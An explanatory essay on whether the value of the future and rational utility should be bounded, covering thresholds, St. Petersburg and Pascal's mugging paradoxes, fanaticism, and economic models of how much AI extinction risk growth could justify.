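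Crisp (2003) extended the idea from money to wellbeing. If we can give fine wine either to rich people or to even richer people, it seems odd to insist that the rich should get it because they are worse off. Crisp thinks that compassion explains why the badly off have a special claim, and that it no longer applies above some threshold, which he tentatively put at around 80 years of high-quality life. People below the threshold have absolute priority. Benefits to people above it still count, but none of them has a special claim.

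The main objection is that a threshold gives too much weight to people just below it. If one person is a year short of 80 good years, Crisp's principle seems to imply that giving her that year is better than giving a million 81-year-olds another 50 good years each. He excludes trivial benefits from the priority rule, but a year of life is hardly trivial. A defender could give people below the threshold extra weight rather than absolute priority, but the threshold would then matter less.

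Under either form of the sufficiency view, lives can keep getting better above the threshold. The view could give an AI system a reason to first help people who don't have enough, but it doesn't imply that further improvements would be worthless.

### Values that a small share can satisfy

A small part of a very rich economy could almost fully satisfy Bostrom's resource-satiable values. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers giving everyone in the world $40,000 a year, along with excellent health care and entertainment. For the 2018 population, the income alone would cost about $300 trillion a year, several times the world's output. In an economy 50 to 75 times larger, that income would cost 5% of output.

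An insatiable value, such as the number of happy lives on the total view, never levels off. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the stars humanity could reach might support around 10³⁵ human lives, or at least 10⁵⁸ digital minds. Suppose x units of resources achieve x/(x + 1) of a resource-satiable value's maximum, so that one unit achieves half. In an economy of a million units, a 0.1% share is 1,000 units, which achieves 99.9% of that maximum. For a linear value, the same share achieves 0.1% of what the whole economy could.

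In a very rich world, then, the important thing for satiable values is to get more than nothing. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mainly about giving people cheap meat and only slightly about animals. She allows factory farming while the economy is poor, but restricts it once the economy is rich enough that the cost is trivial. A planner who did not care about animals at all would never restrict it. Differences between satiable and linear values also make room for bargains between the people who hold them.

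Whether a value is satiable can change with technology. Health care looks satiable when it can only restore people to normal health, but it looks much less satiable if each further treatment adds years of life.

### How close is a good future to the best one?

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses an example to show how the limit on a future's value affects whether ensuring survival or improving the future matters more. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the value it could. Making survival certain would gain 2% of the best possible value (20% of 10%). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 72% (80% of 90%), which is 36 times as much. But if a surviving civilisation would already achieve 90%, ensuring survival would matter more, gaining 18% compared with 8% from improving the future.

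Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that almost every plausible moral view is "fussy", meaning that few likely futures are at least half as good as the best one humanity could realistically achieve. On an "easygoing" view, many are. They count a future as half as good if it is as good as a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. Intuitively, though, what they call common-sense utopia seems well past that mark. In this future, about a hundred billion happy and free people live in the solar system at any time, with no war and little suffering, even among animals.

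Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, which is the simplest case, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation would have to settle most of those galaxies and also use their resources in nearly the best way. If the best use produces far more value than most good ones, a universe of happy, free people might still achieve very little of the possible value.

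The table compares three ways of valuing x star systems' worth of good lives, out of about 10²² that humanity could reach.

| Value of x star systems | Share of the maximum from one system | Share from the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 20 billion |
| ln(1 + x) (logarithmic) | 1.4% | 53% |
| x/(x + 1) (low ceiling) | 50% | almost 100% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill set logarithmic views aside because they think these combine the faults of linear and bounded views. But judging by the table, a logarithmic view could be much less demanding than a linear one and still have no upper limit.

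They next consider a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. The universe is vast and may contain many other civilisations, so humanity would add only a little to a large total, and a curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose total value is 1 − 1/c, where c is the amount of good in the universe, and c is already a million units. Adding two units is then worth 1.999998 times as much as adding one. For human purposes, this view is therefore nearly linear and just as fussy as a linear view.

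To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes, but then a policy that is worse for the universe can score higher. Suppose distant aliens are equally likely to produce 0 or 2 units of value. One human policy adds 1 unit either way, for a total of 1 or 3. Another adds 3.1 units if the aliens produce nothing and removes 0.9 if they produce 2, for a total of 3.1 or 1.1. The second policy's higher and lower totals are each 0.1 above the first's, with the same odds. But if we apply x/(x + 1) to humanity's gains, and the same formula with a minus sign to the size of its losses, the first policy scores 0.5 on average and the second scores 0.14.

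### When a trace of suffering outweighs a universe of happiness

Even with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution, the result depends on how a view combines good and bad. It can subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the ceiling to what remains (joint counting), or apply a ceiling to each and then subtract (separate counting). For example, using x/(x + 1) again, 10 units of good and 1 of bad are worth 0.90 under joint counting (the value of 9 units) but only 0.41 under separate counting (0.91 − 0.50). Separate counting therefore ranks this outcome below one with 5 units of good and no bad, which is worth 0.83.

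Moorhouse and MacAskill apply separate counting to a civilisation that fills all 10²² star systems and uses one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, for bad things. They assume that one system's worth of good gets at least halfway to the ceiling, as common-sense utopia is supposed to, and that bads follow a mirror-image curve. The goods are then worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5 or worse, so the future achieves less than half the possible value. The same fraction of the world's current wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent.

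The figure of one in 10²² is the amount of good needed to get halfway to the ceiling, one star system's worth, divided by the size of the civilisation. If getting halfway took a million systems, the critical fraction would be one in 10¹⁶. For the critical fraction to be 1%, getting halfway would have to take 10²⁰ systems, and common-sense utopia would then be worth almost nothing, as on a linear view. If bads weigh more heavily than goods, or have no limit, the critical fraction is even smaller.

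Separate counting has a striking implication for growth. Suppose 1% of a civilisation's resources always goes to bad things, whatever its size.

| Size in star systems | Value with separate counting | Value with joint counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

If goods and bads are counted separately, the best size for a civilisation is about ten star systems. Beyond that, the goods are close to their ceiling while the bads are still far from theirs, so expansion does more harm than good unless the civilisation also reduces its share of bads.

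Joint counting is an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe. If enough galaxies of happiness exactly balanced a million galaxies of suffering, the total value would be zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then raise the future from no better than extinction to more than halfway to the best possible. And if the value of a future has an upper limit but no lower one, even a small risk of a terrible future could make extinction seem preferable.

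They conclude that easygoing views occupy only a narrow part of the range. But the number of ways to build a theory is weak evidence of which theory is true, and the intuition that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as it gets may be stronger than the intuitions against joint counting. Separate counting also needs a rule for what counts as one good or one bad. A happy year with a painful week in it could count as one good, or as 51 good weeks and one bad one, and the totals would differ.

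People who are unsure which view is right also lack a common unit for comparing the views. One method is to score the best feasible future as 1 and extinction as 0 on every view, then average. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the weight of linear views in choices about a fixed number of lives to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill think better methods give linear views more influence than bounded ones, though they call such comparisons very thorny.

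They also argue for fussiness by treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. With scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.02, because one score is near zero. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that this model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. If such futures are likely enough, giving humanity more power could do harm.

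A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but questioned the value of aiming at them. The reader suggested that humanity might do better to make reliable improvements from where it is, since by the series' own account it will probably miss the target. Moorhouse, who was answering questions there, cautioned that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value need not be bleak, because it could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far.

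## Does rational choice require bounded utility?

Moral arguments do not settle whether the value of a future has a ceiling, but decision theorists have a separate reason to want one. Some gambles lead an agent with unbounded utility to make choices that look absurd, whatever it values. Several economists have concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded.

### The St. Petersburg game

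The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of such a gamble in a letter of 1713. In its modern form, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and $2ⁿ on the nth. Half the time the player wins only $2, and three quarters of the time no more than $4. But the average winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

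which grows without limit. Someone who maximizes average winnings should therefore pay any price to play. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that few of us would pay even $25, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested that 20 million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than 10 million. That is a satiable preference, and it makes the game's value finite. If extra money stops mattering above 2²⁴ dollars, or about $17 million, the first 24 flips each add $1 to the average and all the later ones together add another $1, so the game is worth $25.

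Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, used the logarithm instead. The utility of the nth prize is then n × ln 2, and the average is 2 × ln 2, or ln 4. For someone with no other money, the game is as good as a sure $4. Someone with $1,000 should pay up to about $11, and a millionaire up to about $21.

The economist Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. Suppose the nth prize is 10^(2^n) dollars, so the prizes are $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on. Each possible flip now adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the average logarithmic utility, so the average is again infinite. The same method works against any unbounded utility function, because for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and a game that pays those prizes has infinite average utility. If utility is bounded, no game's average can exceed the bound, so only bounded utility rules out every game with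 an infinite average.

The table shows the sure sum that is as good as each game for someone with no other money.

| Utility function | Prizes of 2ⁿ dollars | Prizes of 10^(2^n) dollars |
|---|---|---|
| c | no finite sum | no finite sum |
| ln c | $4 | no finite sum |
| 1 − 1/c | $3 | $199 |

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg game because no bank could cover every possible prize, so anyone who offers it is lying. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that a player who gives the offer any chance of being genuine, however small, still has an infinite expected payoff.

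### Which axioms force a bound

An absurd price makes unbounded utility hard to accept, but it doesn't prove that it's irrational. To look for a proof, decision theorists use axioms, which are rules that a rational person's preferences should obey. They prove that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximizing average utility.

The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known set of axioms for rational choice in 1954. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) recounts how Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that these axioms imply bounded utility, which Savage had not foreseen. The economist Kenneth Arrow found the same for a similar set.

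Wakker attributes the bound on utility in Savage's system mainly to completeness, the requirement that a person can rank any two options. The options include gambles with infinitely many possible results. If utility were unbounded, some of these would be St. Petersburg games, which are very hard to rank. For example, a game that always pays $1 more than the St. Petersburg game is surely better, but both have infinite averages. Wakker relaxes completeness, keeps Savage's other axioms, and gets a theory that allows unbounded utility. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) also gives axioms that do not require a bound.

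The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms among those that require utility to be bounded, because they include a continuity axiom. For any three options ranked from worst to best, this axiom requires that some gamble between the worst and the best be exactly as good as the middle one. No outcome can then be infinitely valuable, because even a tiny chance of it would be better than the middle option.

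But the axiom rules out infinite value without imposing a ceiling on utility. Linear utility satisfies it for outcomes of $1, $2 and any larger sum X, since a 1/(X − 1) chance of X, with $1 otherwise, is as good as a sure $2. As *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and it permits unbounded utility.

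Whether the axioms require a bound therefore depends on whether a rational person must be able to rank infinite gambles. Ranking them with unbounded utility has a drawback. When Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extended a theory of the statistician Bruno de Finetti to such gambles in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, they found that an agent sometimes cannot be indifferent between two gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

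### A wasted taxi ride

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how an agent with unbounded utility can lose money. Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game whose result she does not yet know. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a separate St. Petersburg game. The round trip to make the swap costs $50, which the $100 more than covers, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer, as she would have done whatever amount the stranger's ticket had won.

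Lin breaks what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. If a person would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, the principle requires her to prefer it before she knows the answer, even if there are infinitely many possible answers. Lin prefers her own ticket given any result for the stranger's, and she prefers the stranger's given any result for her own. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

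Some philosophers think that each of Lin's choices was reasonable when she made it. They compare a person at two different times to two players in a game, who can each make sensible moves and still end up with a bad result. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence would equally excuse breaking the ordinary version of the principle, which covers questions with finitely many answers and which most decision theorists accept.

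Their argument rules out an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, which is slightly weaker than requiring bounded utility. In another of their examples, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home. She considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park, so she would give up a sure trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. No ordinary utility function describes her preferences, but they don't violate the principle. Combined with continuity, the principle does imply that utility is bounded.

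### Betting the world

Linear utility also has startling implications for finite gambles. Suppose an agent thinks that a world twice as large is twice as good. It can bet on a fair coin flip that makes the world 2.02 times as large on heads and destroys it on tails. The expected size after one bet is 1.01 times the original, so the agent accepts. By the same calculation, it accepts every later bet on these terms, however large the world has become.

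| Number of bets | Chance that the world survives | Size if it survives | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,131 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 2.70 |

After 100 bets, the expected value is 2.7 times the original, but the world has almost certainly been destroyed. If the offers never end, the agent keeps accepting them and eventually destroys the world with probability 1.

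A logarithmic agent refuses these bets, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But it would accept bets matched to its own utility function. Suppose it has 10 units and can take an even chance of ending up with 105 units or 1. The logarithm of 105 is slightly more than twice that of 10, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so it accepts. With 105 units, it would risk falling to 1 for an even chance of about 12,000. After ten such bets, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having more than 1 unit.

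By contrast, an agent with utility x/(x + 1) accepts an even chance of multiplying what it has by 2.02 or losing everything only while it has less than about 0.01 units. Starting with 0.001 units, it would stop after winning four of these bets.

The linear agent is still consistent. If a world twice as large is twice as good, each bet is worth taking. The objection is that the agent will keep risking the world on such bets, however good it already is.

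### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger trying to persuade Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. (The name comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.) Pascal values happy days linearly and without limit, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

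Earlier in the story, Pascal gives a better reply, which is that he thinks the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If his trust always fell at least as fast as the promises grew, a larger promise would never improve the deal. He gives up this defence when he assigns a single probability to the mugger keeping any promise, however extravagant.

A ceiling on utility would also protect Pascal. If nothing could be worth more to him than a million happy days, then at those odds no offer could be worth more than a ten-billionth of a happy day.

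Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with two options. She can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from dying of malaria, or she can fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. If she maximizes expected value and places no upper limit on value, she should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. That choice is fanatical, and the same reasoning holds for a large enough finite number of lives.

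An alternative to capping utility is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But every order of a shuffled deck of cards has a far smaller probability, and one of them always occurs. The philosopher Lara Buchak considers giving small probabilities less weight, for example by squaring them. This gives the original St. Petersburg game a finite value, but the value becomes infinite again if the prizes grow as 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ.

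### The devil's 50,000 offers

Accepting a ceiling on utility is one way to avoid fanaticism, but it has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

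| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks excellent, but a man who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices has one of three unwelcome properties. A *timid* theory at some point allows the man to refuse a swap that slightly lowers his chance of surviving, however many years the devil adds. A *reckless* theory, which is fanatical in the sense used here, ranks a tiny chance of some enormous payoff above any sure thing. A *non-transitive* theory allows one option to beat a second, and the second to beat a third, without the first beating the third.

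The proof uses a series of tickets, each with a slightly lower probability of a larger payoff. If the theory isn't timid, some increase in the payoff always makes up for a small enough cut in the probability. A series of such cuts can bring the probability from certainty down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

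An agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper bound and timid if it does. Non-transitive preferences avoid both but leave the agent open to exploitation. If the man prefers each ticket to the one before and also prefers the first to the last, the devil can trade him through all the tickets and back to the first, charging a fee for every swap.

Recklessness causes problems beyond the cases of the mugger and the donor. A reckless theory has to rank some version of the St. Petersburg game above every prize it could yield, or else reject the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case. With modest further assumptions, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants can build an extremely good world but use nearly all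 their resources to look for an infinite payoff that does not exist. They keep looking even as they become more certain that it is impossible, because they never become completely certain.

### In defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism anyway, because the alternatives are worse. He gives little weight to the intuition against it, since people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

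Another common objection is that maximizing the average works only over many repetitions, and nobody lives long enough to repeat such unlikely gambles until one succeeds. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so some of their gambles will succeed. At odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, however, a reasonable chance of one success requires about 10¹⁰⁰ independent attempts, so his reply works only if the universe contains an immense number of people making such choices.

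One of Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism concerns scale. Suppose an agent chooses between 1 unit of value for certain and a 90% chance of 2 units. He argues that multiplying every amount by 100 shouldn't change its choice, because the two choices have the same structure. But with the bounded utility function x/(x + 1), the sure unit is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.6, so the agent gambles. When the amounts are 100 and 200, the sure option is worth 0.990 and the gamble 0.896, so it takes the sure option. A theory can avoid both fanaticism and this dependence on scale only by being absurdly sensitive to probability. At some point, it must prefer an almost worthless prize to an astronomical one that is very slightly less likely.

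Someone unpersuaded by either side may refuse to rank long shots against sure things. *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, argues that opponents of fanaticism should prefer this view, called permissivism, according to *Summary*, an online outline of the paper. Like Wakker, Tarsney gives up completeness. Permissivism allows an agent either to pay the mugger or to walk away, so the agent needs a further rule to choose between them.

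### What a ceiling costs

An agent with bounded utility turns down enormous gains to avoid tiny risks when it is near its ceiling. Suppose it has x units for certain and its utility is x/(x + 1). Someone offers it an unlimited amount, with a probability r of losing everything. The offer's expected utility is at most 1 − r, so the agent refuses whenever r is more than 1/(x + 1).

| Units it already has | Highest risk of losing everything that it would accept for any gain |
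|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999,999 | 1 in a million |

An agent with this bounded utility function and 999,999 units would refuse to multiply its holdings a trillionfold if the risk were 1 in 500,000. This looks timid to anyone who thinks a trillion times as much good is vastly better, but prudent to someone who believes a million units is nearly the best possible.

Bounding utility doesn't stop an agent from chasing long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. Suppose the history of the world up to now contains 999,999 units of good if the records are right and 9 if they are false, and the chance that they are false is 1 in 1,000. One policy adds 1,000 units if the records are right. Another adds a single unit if they are false. If the records are right, the agent is already so close to its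 ceiling that 1,000 more units barely matter to it. It therefore values the second policy about 9,000 times as much as the first, and would choose it despite being almost certain that it will achieve nothing.

The utopia case also shows that a bounded agent's choices can depend on lives it cannot affect. Wilkinson revives an old objection that a choice made today should not depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with distant galaxies. Suppose there is an even chance that a remote galaxy is empty or contains a million units of good lives. One option has a 1% overall chance of creating a million units here, and can do so only if the galaxy is empty. The other creates a trillion units here whenever the galaxy is full. The second option creates a million times as much good with 50 times the probability. But the agent values the first option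 about 20,000 times as highly, because a full galaxy already puts the agent's utility close to its upper bound.

An agent could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference it makes. But it could then prefer policies that leave the universe as a whole worse off, as in the earlier example of the distant aliens.

A lower bound is harder to defend. If y units of suffering have a utility of −y/(y + 1), a world with 999 units has a utility of −0.999, and more suffering can never lower it below −1. The agent would accept a gamble with a 0.2% chance of ending all the suffering and a 99.8% chance of multiplying it by a million, because the gamble's average utility, about −0.998, is slightly higher. Beckstead and Thomas find this less plausible than timidity about good outcomes, because another year of misery seems just as bad however many have come before. Without a lower bound, though,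 the agent would accept any finite sure loss to avoid a tiny risk of a large enough amount of suffering.

### A ceiling on utility or a ceiling on value

In these arguments, utility describes how an agent chooses between gambles, while value describes how good the outcomes are. One can be bounded when the other is not. Suppose a woman believes that each extra happy life is as good as the last, so the value of x lives is x. If she chooses the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average of x/(x + 1), her utility is bounded above by 1. She still ranks outcomes that are certain by the number of happy lives, because x/(x + 1) rises with x, so her bound reflects only caution about risk. Savage's axioms and Lin's wasted fare may give her a reason to choose this way, but they give her no reason to think that later lives are worth less.

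Beckstead and Thomas doubt that caution alone can justify a bound on utility, because it has to be so extreme. Wilkinson aims his argument about scale at people like this woman, whose utility levels off although value does not. The argument has less force against someone who thinks that value itself has a ceiling, since some of Wilkinson's scaled-up gambles would then involve more value than can exist.

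A ceiling on each person's wellbeing doesn't make a utility function bounded. The prizes in a St. Petersburg game could be numbers of lives, and an agent that values each life equally would still give up anything of finite value to play.

Savage's axioms also leave open how high the ceiling on utility should be. Suppose Pascal's utility for x happy days is the bounded function x/(x + 10²⁰). The mugger's offer is still worth about 99 times as much to him as his wallet, so he pays. To be sure of refusing every offer at those odds, he would have to replace 10²⁰ with a number below about 10¹⁶, and the axioms permit either choice. To choose, he has to decide how much another happy day would benefit him when he has already had a great many.

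## How much risk is further growth worth if wellbeing levels off?

A society with a dangerous but very productive technology has to decide how much extra wealth would benefit people who are already well off, and what risk of losing everything that benefit would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones applied the standard formula for diminishing returns to this choice and found that the answer depends heavily on η, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer.

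In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of human extinction for each year it runs. Society decides how many years to run it and then switches it off for good. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that consumption stays constant afterwards.

### When to switch the AI off

Let c be consumption per person, with today's level as 1. Write g for the growth rate (0.10), δ (the Greek letter delta) for the yearly risk (0.01) and T for the number of years. Consumption reaches e^(gT), humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and extinction has a utility of 0. Expected utility is therefore

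e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = e^(gT).

Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c), the added chance of extinction times what people would lose. It gains g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times its marginal utility, u′(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. (Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into an amount of consumption, and dividing by c converts that into years.) The right side is 0.10/0.01 = 10. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

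Jones estimates that a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption. Common US figures value the life of a 40-year-old at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and he takes annual consumption to be $40,000 a person. Another year of AI then loses 1% of 6, or 0.06 years of consumption, and gains 0.10, so it is worth running. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption to them, and once it is worth 10, the gain no longer exceeds the loss.

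With logarithmic utility, the value of a year is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c is 4. Consumption is then about 55 times today's. Reaching that level takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With η = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. That takes only 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%.

The constant 7 in Jones's utility function applies only while people are alive, so it determines how much better life is than death. A constant added to every outcome, including death, would not change any choice. Jones chose 7 to make today's utility 6. Because 7 is also the upper limit on utility, no amount of wealth could make a year more than one sixth better than a year at today's consumption.

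The table gives Jones's results for η = 1, 2 and 3, and applies his formula to other values.

| η | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or less | no limit | never stops | approaches 100% |
| 0.95 | about 840 times today's | 67 | 49% |
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 1.15 | 6.2 times | 18 | 17% |
| 1.26 | 3.7 times | 13 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 2.3 times | 8 | 8% |
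| 2 | 1.6 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.4 | 2% |

At η = 0.9 or below, utility eventually grows by at least 1% for each year of AI, enough to offset the 1% risk indefinitely. Society then keeps risking the world, as the linear agent does.

Values of η from 0.75 to 1.15 fit people's choices between gambles, and they imply anything from never stopping to stopping after 18 years. The estimate from life satisfaction, 1.26, implies stopping after 13 years. Utility has a ceiling when η is 1.15 or 1.26, yet society still accepts at least a 12% risk of extinction in both cases, because a ceiling makes people cautious only if they are already fairly close to it.

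The yearly risk matters at least as much, and Jones says he made up his figures for it. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on for any η of 1 or above.

### How much better is life than death?

We can estimate η, the curvature, from studies of income and wellbeing, but not the starting value of 6. That value depends on how good life is compared with death, and survey researchers don't ask people which score on the ladder would be no better than being dead.

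Suppose that ladder scores measure utility. The average in rich countries is 6.7, and each extra unit of log income adds 0.4 points. If a score of 0 were as bad as death, a year of life would be worth 6.7/0.4, or about 17 years of consumption, and even a 1% yearly risk would be too high to start. To get Jones's value of 6, a score of 4.3 would have to be as bad as death. The average in low-income countries is 4.5, so many people there would have lives not worth living, which is hard to believe. Either 6 is too low or the ladder is a poor measure of utility.

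Estimates of the value of life are uncertain too. In a later paper, Jones uses consumption of $56,000 per person, which lowers the starting value to about 4.5. Society would then run the AI for 55 years with logarithmic utility and about 7 years with η = 2, and would be willing to start even at a 2% yearly risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead set utility to zero at bare subsistence. In their model, society chooses between 1.75% growth without advanced AI and much faster growth with it, at some risk of immediate extinction. If growth with AI is 10% and the discount rate is 3%, the highest acceptable risk is 19.5% at η = 1, 0.18% at η = 1.5 and less than 0.001% at η = 2.

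All three results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At η = 2, their utility would be within one part in 47,000 of its ceiling, so growth could hardly benefit them. If people consumed 100 times the subsistence level, which is more realistic for a rich country, the acceptable risk at η = 2 would be about 0.4%, more than 400 times as high. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that society should tolerate almost no risk therefore depends heavily on the consumption level at which they set utility to zero.

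### If AI also lengthens lives

Faster growth may also bring better medicine. In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently, with a one-off risk of extinction, or does without it and grows by 2% a year. People start with a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk society should accept.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
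|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With η = 2, longer life matters far more than infinite wealth. To see why, add up the utility of all future years, counting each year 2% less than the one before (1% for discounting and 1% for deaths). Because utility is 7 − 1/c, the total without AI is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.

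Raising growth from 2% to 10% increases the total from 325 to 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 341.7, so society should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption, which removes the second term, would raise the total only to 350. If the death rate also halves, the 0.02 in the first term falls to 0.015, which raises the total to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%. Longer lives justify more risk because they add years, while wealth can improve each year by only a sixth.

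The weight society gives to the distant future therefore matters. If lifespans stay the same, lowering the discount rate enough in Jones's model reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at η = 2 from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy more of what society values. If the death rate halves, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Part of that rise occurs because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population keep growing faster. In a simpler case with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

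Population growth affects the calculation in the same way as longer lives. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, points out that in the first model, population growth caused by AI directly offsets the risk. If AI adds 0.5% to the population for each year it runs, a 1% risk counts as only 0.5%. With η = 2, society would then run the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5 and accept a 10% risk of extinction. This holds only if adding happy people is as good as the total view says. On that view, society may still accept a large risk even if wealth can improve each person's life only up to a low limit.

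### People who are alive now

Someone who cares only about existing people may accept much greater risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

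(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

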